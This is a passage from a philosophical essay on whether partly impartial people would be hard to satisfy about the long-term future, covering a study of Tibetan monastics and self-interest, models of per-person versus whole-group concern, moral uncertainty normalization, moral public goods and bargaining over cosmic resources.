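Parfit's claim about personal identity is easier to test than most because some people grew up with a similar doctrine. Tibetan Buddhism teaches that no self persists from one moment to the next, and that understanding this should make a person less afraid of death and more generous. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested both predictions with Tibetan monastics in India, lay Buddhists, Hindus and Americans.

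The monastics seemed to accept the doctrine. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their connection to their future selves at 6 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 79. All of the monastics rated their connection to themselves in five years at zero. Nearly all said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death.

The researchers then asked 1,181 people, none of them lay Buddhists, to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. The researchers repeated the question, varying the stranger's gain from a month or less to more than five years.

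| Group | Would keep the medicine even if the stranger gained over five years |
|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 72 per cent |
| Hindus in India | 34 per cent |
| Non-religious Americans | 31 per cent |
| American Christians | 26 per cent |

Parfit's argument would lead us to expect the opposite. The monastics were also far more afraid than any other group that death would destroy the self, although Buddhist scholars had said that a good Buddhist should hardly fear this.

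Nichols and colleagues consider several explanations. The monastics may have been more honest than everyone else, or may have thought that their own lives would do more good than a stranger's. The researchers themselves suggest that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel, as everyone does, that they are the person in their memories. Buddhist philosophers similarly distinguish between a belief in the self that argument can remove and an innate sense of self that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study tested what happens when people accept a doctrine about the self, but not what happens when they stop feeling that they are one. It suggests that being persuaded by Parfit's premises need not make anyone more generous.

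The choices also give a rough measure of partiality. Someone who keeps six months of life when a stranger could have had five years values their own time at least ten times as much as the stranger's. A factor of ten would make no difference when the alternative is 10²² lives. But the longest extension on offer was "more than five years", so we can't tell from the answers whether a monk has a factor of twelve or would not give up the six months for any number of strangers.

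## Whether a small impartial part makes the whole agent fussy

A person's impartial aims can determine how they use nearly every star and still make little difference to how good the future is by their own standards. Suppose a woman has everything she wants for her own life, and using the remaining stars perfectly would raise the value of the future only from 0.95 to 1 on her scale. She decides what to do with those stars out of concern for strangers, in line with the argument's third step, because she has no other use for them. But the future was already near-best on her scale before she used any of them. The fourth step, which concludes that the whole person is fussy, therefore needs a further premise about how much each part of her can contribute to the future's value.

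### How much each part can add

Let S be the most that the woman's wants for herself can add to the value of a future, compared with extinction. Let M be the most that her impartial aims can add, and let r = M/S. Now take a future that fully meets her own wants and achieves a fraction q of the impartial value in the best feasible future. It is worth S + qM to her, out of a possible S + M. Dividing both by S gives

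v = (1 + rq) / (1 + r).

For v to reach some threshold t, we need 1 + rq to be at least t(1 + r), which means that q must be at least

t − (1 − t)/r.

A mostly-great future therefore needs a q of at least 0.5 − 0.5/r, and a near-best one needs at least 0.9 − 0.1/r. If the formula for either future gives zero or less, meeting her own wants is enough to reach it.

| r | q needed for 0.5 | q needed for 0.9 |
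|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 0.9 |

(When r is 1, her own wants bring the future to exactly 0.5, so any impartial value at all makes it mostly great.)

A woman with an r of 0.1 is easygoing as long as her own life is likely to go well, since that alone makes the future worth 0.91. With an r of 10, she is nearly as hard to satisfy as someone who cares only about strangers. When r is very large, her own life hardly counts, so she would regard a future in which she died tomorrow as mostly great if strangers got 60 per cent of what was possible.

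In principle, we could measure r with a single gamble. Suppose the woman can either have a wonderful life on a comfortable planet while every other star goes to waste, or take a chance p of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. If she is indifferent, p equals 1/(1 + r). Someone who insists on at least an even chance has an r of 1 or less, and someone who would accept a chance as low as one in eleven has an r of 10. Most people would probably want good odds before risking such a life, which suggests a small r, but few of them can picture what could exist around the other stars.

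### Caring about each person or about everyone together

The size of r depends on what the woman gives weight to. One possibility is *per-person* concern, in which each stranger's good life is worth some fixed fraction of her own. Suppose she counts her own life as much as a million strangers' lives, so that few people would call her an altruist. If each of the 10²² stars within reach could support 10¹⁰ good lives, the total would be 10³² lives, and r would be 10³² divided by a million, or 10²⁶.

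She may instead have *whole-group* concern, giving a fixed weight to everyone else taken together and judging outcomes by the share of the achievable good that the others get. If she cares about all others together as much as about herself, r is 1, however many others there could be. Her concern is still linear in resources, since settling half of the stars gives her half of the impartial value.

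| What she gives weight to | r with 8 billion possible lives | r with 10³² possible lives |
|---|---|---|
| Each stranger, a millionth as much as herself | 8,000 | 10²⁶ |
| Each stranger, an eight-billionth as much as herself | 1 | about 10²² |
| All strangers together, as much as herself | 1 | 1 |
| All strangers together, a tenth as much as herself | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The women in the second and third rows would treat the world's present population identically. They differ only in how they would treat people who do not exist yet, and this makes their values of r differ by a factor of about 10²².

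So linear concern alone does not make a person fussy, and the form of the concern matters more than its strength. If the woman in the first row cared a thousand times less about each stranger, her r would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³, and the thresholds would not visibly change. To bring r down to 1, she would have to value her own life as much as the lives of 10³² others. The four-step argument is supposed to work however small a person's impartial concern is. It very nearly does for per-person concern, but it fails for whole-group concern even at fairly high weights.

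In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, which is about moral views rather than whole people, Holden Karnofsky accepts something like the per-person form. He writes that ethical decisions can be "taken over" by the chance to help a large number of people.

### Multiplying and dividing

When people answer questions about large numbers, their concern often looks more like the whole-group form. *Scope Insensitivity* describes an experiment in which three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their answers were $80, $78 and $88, which is 4 cents a bird for the first group and about a twentieth of a cent for the last. Perhaps they were paying to solve "the bird problem", whatever its size, or perhaps their concern levels off after the first few thousand birds, and either explanation would keep r small.

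A person who notices this pattern in themselves could resolve it in two ways. They could multiply what they feel for one bird or one stranger by the number affected. Or they could divide what they feel for the whole group by that number and conclude that each individual matters very little to them. Wei Dai, who named the second option in response to the slogan "shut up and multiply", argues in *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022) that the two look symmetrical and that we should be unsure which to choose.

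One commenter on Dai's post defends multiplying by arguing that our feelings evolved in tribes of a few hundred people, and that beyond roughly that size they stop growing in proportion to the number of people. The commenter concludes that we should trust our feelings at small scales and extend them to large ones. Another objects that the same reasoning would have us drink as much corn syrup as possible, since our taste for sugar also evolved under conditions that no longer hold. Dai adds that the same tribes raided their neighbours, and that if we extend their compassion to everyone, it is unclear why we should not extend their hostility too.

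Another commenter gives what may be the best reason to multiply. They often don't want to help strangers but want to want to, and they have no matching wish to care less. Idealized preferences are those a person reaches by reflecting in ways they endorse, so a one-sided wish about what to want would favour multiplying.

Dai doubts that most people have such a wish. Dai asks whether most people, given a machine that could change how much they care about others, would really choose to care much more about humanity in aggregate than about their friends, family and selves. The machine could also make them care much less about strangers they happen to meet, or leave them as they are. The commenter who takes up the example expects most people to leave themselves alone, out of fear of the machine, and almost nobody to choose to care less about strangers. But the commenter thinks many would accept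 a weaker version of the first option, which would make them care much more about strangers than they do now.

The weaker setting might be enough for the four-step argument. An agent who cares more about each stranger and keeps the per-person form has an enormous r. If the agent instead divides its concern by the number of people, its concern is consistent and linear and r is small, but only if it updates the divisor when that number changes. An agent that divides by the eight billion people alive today and then applies the result to 10³² future people ends up in the second row of the table.

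In Forethought's discussion of which scenarios matter most, MacAskill expects his idealized preferences to be strong at a cosmic scale mainly if beings with very different starting points would converge on the same values. Otherwise, he expects his preferences to stay closer to present common sense.

### How much, and of what kind

A large r makes a person want most of the available impartial value. A civilisation can fall short of this by leaving most of the stars alone, or by settling them all and using them badly. If s is the share of resources it uses and e is how good its uses are on average compared with the best use, q = s × e for a linear aim. Using every star at 40 per cent of the best possible efficiency gives 0.4, which is too little for a mostly-great future when r is very large. Using two-thirds of the stars at 80 per cent gives 0.53, which is enough.

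Someone can want a great deal without being particular. A man might think that all flourishing societies are about equally good, and want as many of them as possible. He needs more than half of the stars for a mostly-great future, but Forethought considers widespread settlement likely if humanity survives. If the settlers mostly build decent societies, he will probably get that future without anyone aiming at it, so he is not fussy despite his enormous r.

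An agent can also be particular about what has value without wanting much of it. If a woman thinks only one kind of society has any value, but the value she places on such societies levels off after a thousand of them, she needs only a tiny fraction of civilisations to get things right. Forethought points out that scale can compensate for inefficiency on a bounded view like hers. Only a linear aim requires most resources to go to nearly the best use.

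Whether a linear aim is fussy therefore depends mostly on how the possible uses of resources compare in value. Forethought argues that value per unit of resources is probably *fat-tailed*, with a few uses far better than nearly all the others. City sizes, personal wealth, scientific citations and the good that health programmes do per dollar all follow this pattern, and experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Forethought suspects that both were exaggerating. It also cites a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

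Taken at face value, the survey implies an extremely heavy tail. If the chance that an experience exceeds intensity x is proportional to 1/x, half of people should report that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Under a bell curve, the top two out of thousands of experiences would usually be close in intensity. But people are poor at putting numbers on such memories, and intensity is not the same as value. The survey also does not measure the resources needed to produce an experience, and the argument is about value per unit of resources.

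Forethought also offers a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. One low score makes the product low, however high the others are. If we take the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future, only about 0.6 per cent of futures in this model are mostly great, which is fussy by the rough 1 per cent standard. But the model makes a score of 0.05 on freedom as likely as a score of 0.95. If people instead get each thing at least half right, so that every factor falls between 0.5 and 1, about 8 per cent of futures are mostly great. The share would be higher still if a society wise enough to do well on one factor tended to do well on the rest.

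Forethought also argues that being unsure whether the tail is fat is enough to make one's expected distribution fat-tailed. This is mathematically correct, since mixing a thin tail with a fat one gives a fat one, but it does not show that a particular person is probably fussy. A one-in-ten chance that a man's idealized preferences rank a few uses far above the rest would make the expected distribution fat-tailed, even though he is probably not fussy.

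The number of possible lives provides a stronger reason. Bostrom's estimate of 10³² lives rises to 10⁵² if the lives are simulated. If someone with a linear aim believes that a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one, a universe full of flourishing biological humans achieves at most 10⁻²⁰ of the value they think was possible. If the same person decides that simulations feel nothing, that universe might be close to the best there could be. One judgement about consciousness can move q from nearly 0 to nearly 1, without any need to compare ecstatic experiences.

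Even if simulated lives count, filling the universe with them may not be enough. Forethought imagines a future full of "happiness machines", blissful but with no real autonomy or growth. If only conscious experience matters, these might be the best use of resources, and a civilisation of rich human striving would be a terrible waste. If knowledge, friendship and achievement matter in themselves, the machines might be nearly worthless. Today the two theories mostly support the same things, such as health and education, but their implications would diverge once people could design minds from scratch.

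Many linear aims are therefore probably fussy as well as greedy. It is less clear that an ordinary person's aims would be. Someone who cares about strangers mainly by wanting them to have what they want may accept a wide range of lives as about equally good, so e could be high for that person across most free and prosperous futures.

### A few harms among many goods

Whether an impartial aim that levels off is easygoing depends on how the person combines good things with bad ones. Such an aim might seem easygoing because a small share of the stars could bring it close to its limit.

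Take the curve V/(V + 1) for the value of V flourishing star systems, and let terrible star systems count against the future in the same way. A person could count goods and bads *separately*, by applying the curve to each and subtracting:

g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1).

Or they could count them *jointly*, by subtracting b from g and then applying the curve to the difference. The table compares the results for a civilisation that occupies all 10²² stars.

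| Star systems | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| All flourishing | about 1 | about 1 |
| One terrible, the rest flourishing | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Nine terrible, the rest flourishing | about 0.1 | about 1 |
| 49 per cent terrible, 51 per cent flourishing | about 0 | about 1 |
| Exactly half terrible | 0 | 0 |

On the separate method, one terrible star system in 10²² removes half of the value. The flourishing systems cannot make up for it, because their value has already reached its limit. The same proportion of the world's roughly $400 trillion of wealth would be four millionths of a cent. Very few possible futures have so little go wrong, so a person with such an aim is fussy about harm even though they are easily satisfied with good things.

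The joint method avoids this but has its own odd consequence, which Forethought calls scale tipping. On this method, if half of the star systems are terrible and half are flourishing, the future is no better than extinction, yet turning five terrible systems into flourishing ones would make it near-best. It is hard to believe that such a small change to such a mixed universe could matter so much. If there is no limit on how bad things can be, the joint method may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

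Forethought finds separate counting more natural, and many people probably would too. A distant city's happiness doesn't seem to make a prisoner's torture any less bad. An agent with whole-group concern might instead care about the *proportion* of lives that go badly. One terrible system in 10²² would then be negligible. The drawback is that the prisoner's torture would matter less the more happy strangers there were.

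A small r only partly protects against fussiness about harm, because it measures how much the impartial part can add, not how much it can take away. Suppose r is 0.1 and the woman's own wants are fully met. If bads have the same limit as goods, misery everywhere else cannot reduce the value of the future below about 0.82. But if each terrible system subtracts 1 from q without limit, six of them out of 10²² would bring the value below 0.5. She could therefore care ten times as much about her own life as about all the good that strangers could enjoy, and still be very hard to satisfy.

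Linear aims are less sensitive to rare harms. If goods and bads weigh equally and 1 per cent of resources go to bads, q falls only from 1 to 0.98. MacAskill tentatively gives bads like suffering four to ten times the weight of goods, which would put q between 0.89 and 0.95. With a weight of 100, q would be slightly negative.

### Treating the two parts as rival theories

If the woman doesn't know how to compare her own happiness with that of a galaxy of strangers, we might borrow a method from the study of moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which of two moral theories is right faces a similar problem, since the theories may not share a unit of value. *Normalization* rescales the theories' values so that they can be added.

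The simplest version makes the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future the same for every theory. Forethought uses this method to average one unbounded and two bounded views. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, so its average value is 0.53. If the method is applied to the two parts of a person, r equals the ratio of their weights. The forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* has an example with 10 per cent total utilitarianism and 90 per cent moral egoism. If those were the weights of a person's two parts, r would be 1/9, and meeting the person's own wants would bring the value of the future to exactly 0.9.

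This is the same as whole-group concern, and Forethought objects to it. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone who normalised in this way would have had to give each distant life less than a billionth of its former weight. Forethought thinks it absurd that an unbounded moral view should lose influence because more turns out to be at stake.

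The objection also has some force when applied to a person. A woman who would have given up a year of her life to save a distant planet would, after reading about the new telescopes, give up less than a tenth of a second. But per-person concern changes just as sharply in the other direction. The same news would reduce the share of value in her own life, and in the lives of everyone she loves, to less than a billionth of what it was before. Some people would find that at least as hard to accept.

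A second method, variance normalization, rescales each part so that its value has the same variance across the options. Suppose the woman's own wants are fully met in half of all futures and not met at all in the other half, so their standard deviation is 0.5. If her impartial aims are fully achieved in 1 per cent of futures and not at all in the rest, their standard deviation is about 0.1. Equalising the two makes r about 5. If only one future in a million achieves her impartial aims, r is 500. The harder her impartial part is to satisfy, the more influence this method gives it, and the fussier she becomes as a whole. Unequal weights can offset this. With 99 per cent of the weight on her own wants, the two values of r fall to about 0.05 and 5.

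Forethought also compares pairs of views by looking for something they agree on. We can do the same within one person. The woman's impartial part cares about her as well as about strangers, so both of her parts value her own good life. If we use that life as the common unit, each stranger's life has a fixed value in that unit. This is per-person concern, and under it r is enormous.

The choice of method affects what she should do. In a simplified version of one of Forethought's examples, a safe option gives a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A bolder option gives a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 30 per cent chance of extinction. If both good outcomes meet her own wants, the bolder option is better for her whenever r is above about 0.38. The first method gives an r of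 1 with equal weights, so she would choose the bolder option, but she would not with the 10 and 90 per cent weights.

Forethought concludes that the most plausible methods give extra influence to unbounded views and are therefore fussy themselves. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that normalization ignores how much is at stake. Someone might have equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a joke religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Normalization gives the two views equal influence, even though it seems that this person should put much more effort into helping the poor than into bowling.

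The objection is stronger for wants than for moral theories. If we normalised all of a man's wants and gave them equal weight, his slight wish for shrines to himself would count as much as his love for his children. To avoid that, we need weights that reflect how much he cares about each, but those weights are what we were trying to find. Baker also notes that any moral theory has *amplifications*, which agree with it about every case but hold that everything matters k times as much. We can't tell from a theory's verdicts which amplification is right. Likewise, a person's impartial concern ranks outcomes for strangers the same way whatever its weight against the person's own life. Only the person's choices between themselves and strangers can determine that weight.

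Another idea would reduce r in our universe. *Moral trade impact distributions and large worlds* describes moral theories negotiating before anybody knows how large the world is. Theories that add up value across people would trade influence over small worlds for more influence over large ones, and might give up all their influence over finite worlds to control infinite ones. If a woman's impartial part had made such a deal with her selfish part, it would have little influence over what she does in a universe with only 10²² stars. But no such deal took place, so she would have to decide to honour a bargain that her two parts would have made before she knew any physics, and she could reasonably ask why she should.

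### People without a numerical ranking

All of this assumes that the woman has a definite r. Forethought sets aside people whose preferences among futures cannot be represented by numbers, though most people today are probably like this. They might be unable to say whether a long and happy life for themselves is better or worse than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flourishing galaxy, even though they don't think the two are equally good.

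People in the bird experiment who offered $88 to save 200,000 birds might well offer close to $80 to save a batch of 2,000, and then the same again for the next batch. They would then pay up to $8,000 to save the same 200,000 birds in a hundred batches. If their answers depend this much on whether the birds come in one batch or a hundred, there may be no fact about how much the birds are worth to them, and the same would be true of strangers on distant planets.

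A person doesn't need a complete ranking to count as fussy or easygoing, though. Whether a future is mostly great depends on one comparison, between having that future for certain and a fair coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Someone who can't put a number on how good any future is may still be sure that he wouldn't risk a peaceful and happy world on that toss. If, after careful thought, he would also refuse the toss for most of the likely futures, he is easygoing.

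If he is not sure what r should be, we can let it take a range of values. Suppose he finds anything from 0.1 to 10²⁶ reasonable, and a future meets all his own wants but achieves only 1 per cent of the possible impartial value. This future is worth 0.91 to him at the bottom of the range and 0.01 at the top. He can still say that more impartial value would be better, since that is true for every r in the range. But he can't say whether the future is mostly great by his standards, because the answer depends on which r he uses.

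Further reflection might narrow the range, but the argument succeeds only if that reflection rules out the small values. He could rule them out by deciding that each stranger has a fixed worth to him, however many strangers there are. If he decided instead that humanity as a whole matters to him about as much as his own life does, the range would narrow just as much, but he would be easy to please.

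## When many such agents share resources

A person deciding alone how to use their wealth may give nothing to a cause they care about, because their gift alone would achieve too little to be worth the cost. If many people share the concern, they may all give nothing, even though each would happily give if the others did too. What happens to the galaxies would then depend both on what people want and on how well they coordinate.

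### A thousand nobles and a million peasants

In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together, so he gives each peasant a millionth of the weight he gives himself. Welfare is logarithmic in income.

Suppose a peasant earns $1,000 a year and a noble earns $10 million. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for the peasant as for the noble. But the noble cares a million times less about the peasant than about himself. Keeping the dollar is therefore worth 100 times as much to him as giving it away, so no noble gives anything.

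Now suppose the king proposes to tax every noble one dollar, which would bring the peasants $1,000. Each noble values that benefit at ten times his cost, so he supports the tax even though he would never make the gift.

He would support a heavy tax, too. If the nobles pay a fraction t of their income and the peasants share the proceeds equally, each noble's income is multiplied by 1 − t and each peasant's by 1 + 10t, because the nobles together earn ten times as much as the peasants together. A noble therefore wants to maximise

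ln(1 − t) + ln(1 + 10t),

which is largest when t is 0.45. Nobles and peasants then have equal total incomes, and a noble regards the result as being as good as if his own income had tripled and the peasants had stayed poor. Christiano says the nobles would prefer even a 90 per cent tax to no tax. That is about the limit, since at 90 per cent a noble has a tenth of his old income, a peasant has ten times as much as before, and the two changes cancel out in the noble's eyes.

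Nobles across a wide range of generosity would want the tax but not donate unprompted. They would want some tax if they gave each peasant more than a ten-millionth of the weight they give themselves, but they would donate unprompted only above a ten-thousandth. These thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, which is the number of nobles. In a country with a hundred million equally rich taxpayers, they would differ by a factor of a hundred million.

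Relief of poverty in this kingdom is a **moral public good**, meaning something many people want to exist for moral reasons but each would rather have others pay for. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) credits the economist Milton Friedman with first noticing the problem. Friedman wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help the poor if everyone else did. Forethought also notes the irony that Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who thought that if nearly everyone wants the hungry fed, someone kind will feed them without help from politicians.

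### Ten billion people and three goods

The nobles' wants for themselves level off, but the person in Forethought's example with three goods also has an idiosyncratic want that does not. Now suppose that everyone has that person's utility function,

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is spending on basics, y is spending on copies of oneself, and g is everyone's combined spending on the shared good. Nobody values anyone else's basics or copies. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

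**One ruler.** As before, a single person with all the money spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies.

If ten billion people have $10,000 each and don't coordinate, each faces the same trade-offs as the ruler. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies, for a total of $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on copies.

**Coordination.** Suppose everyone agrees to contribute equally to the shared good. Each extra dollar per person then adds $10 billion to it, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person. This is twice the value of a dollar's worth of copies, so nobody buys copies. An extra dollar spent on basics is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.05 when x is 100. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

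| | Basics | Copies of oneself | Shared good | Utility of each person with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Ten billion people, coordinating | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Coordination nearly doubles everyone's utility, although nobody cares more about anyone else than before. The man with a slight wish for shrines to himself and an even slighter concern for strangers spends almost everything on shrines when he acts alone. But he would agree to give them up if he could coordinate with enough people who share his concern for strangers and have no interest in his shrines.

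The number of people an agreement needs before it funds the shared good depends on how much more each person values their idiosyncratic goods than the shared one. In this example the ratio is five billion, so an agreement among four billion people would fund none of the shared good. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. Once a group is large enough, it hardly matters how selfish or generous its members are, provided that each cares at least a little about the shared good.

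### When spreading wealth does not help

If wants for oneself level off, dividing wealth among more people can leave less for strangers. If the woman who values x dollars for herself at ln x and each dollar for strangers at 10⁻⁹ owned the whole $100 trillion, she would keep $1 billion and give away the rest. If 100,000 people like her had $1 billion each, none would have more than they would keep for themselves, so strangers would get nothing. If they coordinated, each would keep only $10,000, and strangers would again get all but $1 billion.

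When agents' own wants have a hard ceiling, dividing resources among many of them may leave less for the shared good, even if they coordinate. Forethought considers people with the utility function min(1, x) + kg, where x is what a person keeps and g is the size of the shared good. Suppose k is 0.0005 and there are 10,000 units of resources. A single owner keeps one unit and puts 9,999 into the shared good. If a thousand people own ten units each, they could agree to contribute the unit each would otherwise keep. This would add 1,000 units to the shared good, worth 0.5 to each person, but keeping the unit is worth 1. Everyone therefore keeps one unit, and the shared good gets 9,000.

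These people would have given the same 9,000 without any agreement, because they had no other use for it. The loss from dividing the wealth is also trivial at a large enough scale. If eight billion people each needed one star system to satisfy their own wants, they would together use less than a trillionth of the 10²² star systems within reach. So people whose only linear aim is shared have little need to coordinate once they are rich enough. The difficulty comes mainly from idiosyncratic wants that never stop competing with the shared aim for resources, but also from logarithmic and similar wants, which can compete with it for a very long time.

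Coordination achieves nothing if people spend fixed shares of their money on each good, regardless of how much that money buys. If everyone in the three-good example always put 1 per cent into the shared good, it would get $1 trillion under all three arrangements. Forethought notes that if such fixed shares come from a bargain between a selfish and an impartial part of each person, the impartial part values its own spending on the good. The good is then no longer fully public, because other people's contributions do nothing to satisfy that part. Fixed shares fit ordinary giving today fairly well, so this exception is serious unless wealth or reflection changes how people decide.

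### Getting everyone to pay

People have a reason to stay out of an agreement even when all of them would gain from it. In the three-good example, someone who kept their $10,000 while everyone else paid would have a utility of about 755, compared with 505 for the people who paid.

One remedy is an *assurance contract*, in which people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block the contract. If only 90 per cent must sign, each person may hope to be among the 10 per cent who don't pay. Forethought models a thousand people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own idiosyncratic goods and can each sign up to pay $1. With a 90 per cent requirement, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

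Larger groups do better if the value each person places on the shared good stays the same, because each dollar paid then brings in more. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1 per cent, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 per cent, it succeeds only 0.001 per cent of the time, even though each person would get a benefit worth $900 for a $1 payment if it did. These figures come from a model in which people decide once, simultaneously and without talking. Forethought is less sure about arrangements with several rounds, in which people could see who had paid before.

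Better technology might make free-riding harder in some ways and easier in others. If people could reliably show what they value, the organisers of a public good could draw up a contract that everyone they asked to pay would sign. But anyone who saw this coming could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the good. The organisers would then not ask them to pay, and they would still get something they had valued before the change. If everyone did this, nobody would pay for the good.

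Forethought concludes that the best arrangement is probably widely shared power under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. But such a government also taxes people who don't value those goods, and a majority may refuse to fund what a minority cares about. The problem can also arise between governments. In an example of Christiano's, people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each government might then send abroad only a tenth of what it redistributes, though everyone would prefer a treaty committing every government to send half.

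Forethought also suggests that some people might treat their own choice as evidence of what similar reasoners in distant parts of the universe will choose. Even a lone ruler who thought this way could have a reason to fund the shared good and would gain nothing by trying to free-ride.

### Shared goods that are worthless or bad

People can agree to use resources in ways that are worthless or harmful. Forethought's examples include punishing wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than nothing, and leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves, which Forethought counts as having no value. If people spent those resources on themselves instead, the result might be slightly good.

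People also won't necessarily coordinate on the good that the most people share. Suppose a nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to copies of himself, 0.01 if it benefits his nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to a good that everyone values. A billion of the world's ten billion people are fellow nationalists. If the nationalists all agree to give up a unit each for their nation, the agreement is worth 10 million to him. If the whole world agrees to do the same for the good that everyone values, that is worth only 1 million to him, so he joins the nationalists.

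Coordination can strengthen the wants that lie between self-interest and impartial concern, such as the spread of a nation or a faith, because it favours the wants that best combine strong feeling with many supporters. Impartial concern has the advantage only in the number of people who could share it. Even an agreement among all humans might favour minds like ours over other minds that could flourish more with the same resources.

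### Why satiable wants are cheap in a bargain

People who want different things can also trade. In an example from Forethought, most people think the common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave every other galaxy to the utilitarians. The majority would have nearly everything they wanted, and the utilitarians would lose about one 20-billionth of what they could have had. Either group would give up little by accepting this deal, even if it held most of the power.

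In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler applies similar reasoning to wants that are only logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources adds the same value. Suppose that two parties each own half of a fixed stock of resources. If one raises its share to 90 per cent, it gains 0.85 of a doubling, and the other loses 2.3 doublings. If cooperation instead made the total a thousand times larger, an equal split would give each party about 10 doublings, and a 90 per cent share would give about 10.8. Drexler argues that getting a substantial share of the growth then matters much more than getting more than the other side.

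The extra 0.85 of a doubling is as large as it was before. Drexler in effect acknowledges this in a footnote, where he points out that the logarithmic model values a doubling from $100,000 and one from $100 million equally, though most people would much prefer the first. So the logarithm alone does not make greed less rewarding, but growth does give a greedy party more to lose.

Suppose a party that tries to take 90 per cent of the new total might cause a conflict that leaves it with only what it had at the start. With a logarithmic want, the attempt is a mistake if the chance of conflict is above about 8 per cent. If half of the new total would fully satisfy the party, no risk is worth taking. With a linear want, the party should accept any risk up to about 44 per cent, and further growth would barely change that figure.

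A person whose wants are partly satiable and partly linear is therefore easier to bargain with while still poor. Forethought observes that if people bargained today, many might get most of what they wanted from goods whose value to them soon levels off. Once they were very rich, they would want more of whatever they valued linearly, which would be much harder to provide. Someone who sold a claim to a distant galaxy for a comfortable house might therefore regret the trade once they had the house.

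### Why two linear aims leave less to trade

Suppose two people own a galaxy each. One cares only about pleasure, the other only about freedom, and both aims are linear. If they could fill both galaxies with societies so blissful and free that they were almost perfect by both standards, each person would have two nearly ideal galaxies instead of one, so trade would double the value each gets. Forethought points out that this is the most two such people can gain. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred people and a society nearly ideal by all hundred standards.

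If the mixed society achieves only a fraction h of the best possible value by each person's standard, each gets 2h instead of 1, so they gain only if h is more than a half. This is unlikely if their aims are fussy, because few uses of a galaxy come close to the best by one fussy standard, and it would be a coincidence if any of those also came close by another.

Similar aims can be especially hard to combine. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie may gain more from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no single act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob.

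A shared good avoids this limit because the gains grow with the number of people. If a million galaxy owners each value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good, each gets a thousand times as much value if they all switch to the shared good. So if reflection gave most people linear impartial aims, it would matter a great deal whether those aims were the same. Two people who both wanted to fill the galaxies with the best possible lives, but disagreed about which lives were best, might gain almost nothing from trading with each other.

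Many of the people competing for galaxies may not be altruists. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear aims as in the whole population. On that guess, if one person in a thousand is an altruist of the relevant kind, 99 per cent of people with linear aims would still want something else.

### Do patient people gain influence?

Over a long enough period, the mix of wants in a society may change even if nobody changes their mind. Christiano argued in 2013 that people who care about the distant future will gradually gain influence over it, because they have a reason to save, acquire resources and pass on their values. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 5 per cent a year, and one spends all the returns while the other reinvests them. After a century, the saver has about 130 times as much.

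The same could happen within one person. If a man invests 1 per cent of his wealth for strangers at 5 per cent a year, and spends all the returns from the other 99 per cent, the strangers' fund will be the larger after about 94 years. An ordinary lifetime is too short for this to matter much, but a very long one would not be.

Christiano's argument also applies to selfish people who are patient. A man who wants a trillion years of bliss for himself has as much reason to save as any altruist. Christiano expected narrowly personal wants to die out eventually, and thought that people's long-run wants are mostly close to his own. Forethought doubts the second claim, since patient people may be devoted to a misguided ideology. It adds that if people settle the most important questions soon, patient people won't have time to gain an advantage by saving.

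*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) develops the worry about ideology with a model in which groups spread at different rates. If patient people with good values begin as 1 per cent of the population and spread 50 per cent faster than everyone else, they make up about 60 per cent after ten periods. Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who care just as much about the future, begin as 0.2 per cent and spread 20 per cent faster still. The patient people with good values then peak at just over 20 per cent and decline, while the fanatics keep growing.

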